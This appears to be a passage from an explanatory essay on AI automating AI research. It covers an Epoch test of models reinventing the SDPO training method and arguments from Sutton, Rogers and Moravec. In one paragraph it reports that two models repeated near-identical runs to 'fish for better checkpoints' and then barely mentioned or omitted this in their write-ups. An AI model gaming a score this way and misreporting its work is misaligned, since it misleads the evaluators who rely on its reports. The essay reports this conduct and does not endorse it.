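The invention was SDPO, a training method that people had published that January in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Suppose a language model writes a program that crashes. Many training methods would use only the fact that it failed. SDPO shows the model the error message and calculates how likely it would now be to write each part of the same program. The faulty line should become less likely. Training then moves the model towards these new probabilities, so it can learn from its mistake without writing the program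 again.

Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours each on graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, which is as much as one chip provides in about four months. The models had no internet access, and their task was to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch also tried two newer models that had probably read about SDPO during their training:

| Model | Knew of SDPO? | Result |
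|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, or 15% after allowing for its slower training |
| Claude Fable 5 | No | No useful improvement |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably | Tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably | The highest score, using a partial version of SDPO, but still below the original |

Sol's improvement seems to have come from older methods it had access to. Both Sol and Fable 5 also repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Fable 5 barely mentioned the repeated runs in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them at all.

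Epoch then gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, but Fable 5 still did not match the original result. So part of the difficulty was in carrying out an idea, not only in thinking of one.

This test was small and used only one human method for comparison. Owen and Bye say progress has been very fast and that recent models do far better than models would have a year earlier. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a broader test in November, with 25 machine-learning research tasks and 12 hours for each. All five models fell below the target.

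Epoch's results are compatible with DiscoRL's success. Oh and colleagues chose the framework, the games and the score, which left their computer to make a huge number of small adjustments. Epoch's models had to choose their own approach, and they could try far fewer changes because each serious test meant training a language model.

AI does better when the task is narrower. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes TTT-Discover, a system from January 2026 that improved a piece of code used in AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its version was more than 15% better than the best human one. Experts said the strategy resembled that of the best human programmers, "but executed better". By comparison, Muon, a new method a person devised for adjusting a network's connections, cut the time needed to train a small language model by 21%.

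### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, who developed temporal-difference learning, thinks AI researchers should rely on search and learning as much as they can. In *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), he argues that general methods that make use of more computing power eventually beat methods that contain people's knowledge of a subject, because computing keeps getting cheaper. Building in such knowledge helps at first and is satisfying for the researcher, but progress later levels off.

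The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. Many researchers had tried to program a human understanding of chess and were disappointed to lose to "brute force". The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, with programs that combined search and learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn from examples replaced hand-written methods for finding edges and shapes.

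Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so people should program only methods that let a machine discover such things for itself. His argument counts against writing out an adult's knowledge by hand, but engineers could still write the brain's learning algorithm from the top down. DiscoRL extends the argument by using automated search to find the learning algorithm too.

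The researchers who lost at chess had only a rough idea of how people think, and Sutton's examples show that partial knowledge like theirs often becomes a hindrance as computers improve. The building claim is about complete understanding, so the lesson doesn't directly refute it.

### Whose knowledge?

Rogers (2026) argues in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* that language models are not the triumph for Sutton's view that they appear to be, even though companies improved them enormously by using more computing power. She points out that Sutton wrote about the knowledge researchers build into a system and left out the knowledge in its training data. A program can generate as many games of chess as it needs, but people have to write the texts that describe their world. A model trained on another language model's text still depends on people, because that other model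 learned from them.

Rogers concludes that better language models will always need better human knowledge as well as better engineering. Sutton is undecided about language models. In 2025 he said they were "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", and wondered whether systems that learn from experience would replace them.

Rogers's criticism is convincing for subjects where the facts come from people, such as customs or history, but less so where a machine can check its own answers. DiscoRL fits Sutton's account better than language models do because it learned from games, although people designed those games. *GREMLIN* (2026) tries to remove this dependence on human design by replacing the games with 16 environments generated by random neural networks. It is still unclear whether longer training on such environments could produce a competitive learning rule.

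Trask accepts that babies and animals don't learn the way language models do, but thinks using human knowledge is an advantage, because a machine that learns from text gets discoveries that were very hard for people and evolution to make.

### Moravec's plan to retrace evolution

In an essay for Edge, written when Sony's robot dog Aibo was new, the roboticist Hans Moravec proposed that commercial robots could pass through stages like those in the evolution of vertebrate minds. Engineers would use insight where they had it and trial and error where they didn't. Robots that sold well would survive and lead to the next generation, much as each of our ancestors survived in its own time.

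Moravec thought this would be quicker than understanding brains. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg had observed that building a circuit that behaves in a certain way is usually easier than explaining how an existing circuit does so. Moravec expected simulations of animal nervous systems to help neuroscience, but not to be the first route to human-level machines.

Moravec estimated that technology was moving 10 million times as fast as evolution. The largest nervous systems had doubled in mass about every 15 million years for half a billion years, while personal computers were doubling in power every year. Half a billion years allowed about 33 doublings, enough to turn half a microgram of nerve tissue into about four kilograms. He expected computers to match the power of a human brain in about 30 years.

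AI has not followed the order Moravec proposed. Language models learned to do advanced mathematics while robots still struggled with open-ended manual work, so a machine doesn't have to acquire the abilities of a fish or a mouse first. His path may still be useful for skills that animals have and texts describe badly, such as handling unfamiliar objects.

Sales would be a rough guide to progress. People buy a robot vacuum cleaner because it cleans the floor, and a model that also learned the way a mouse does might cost more without selling better.
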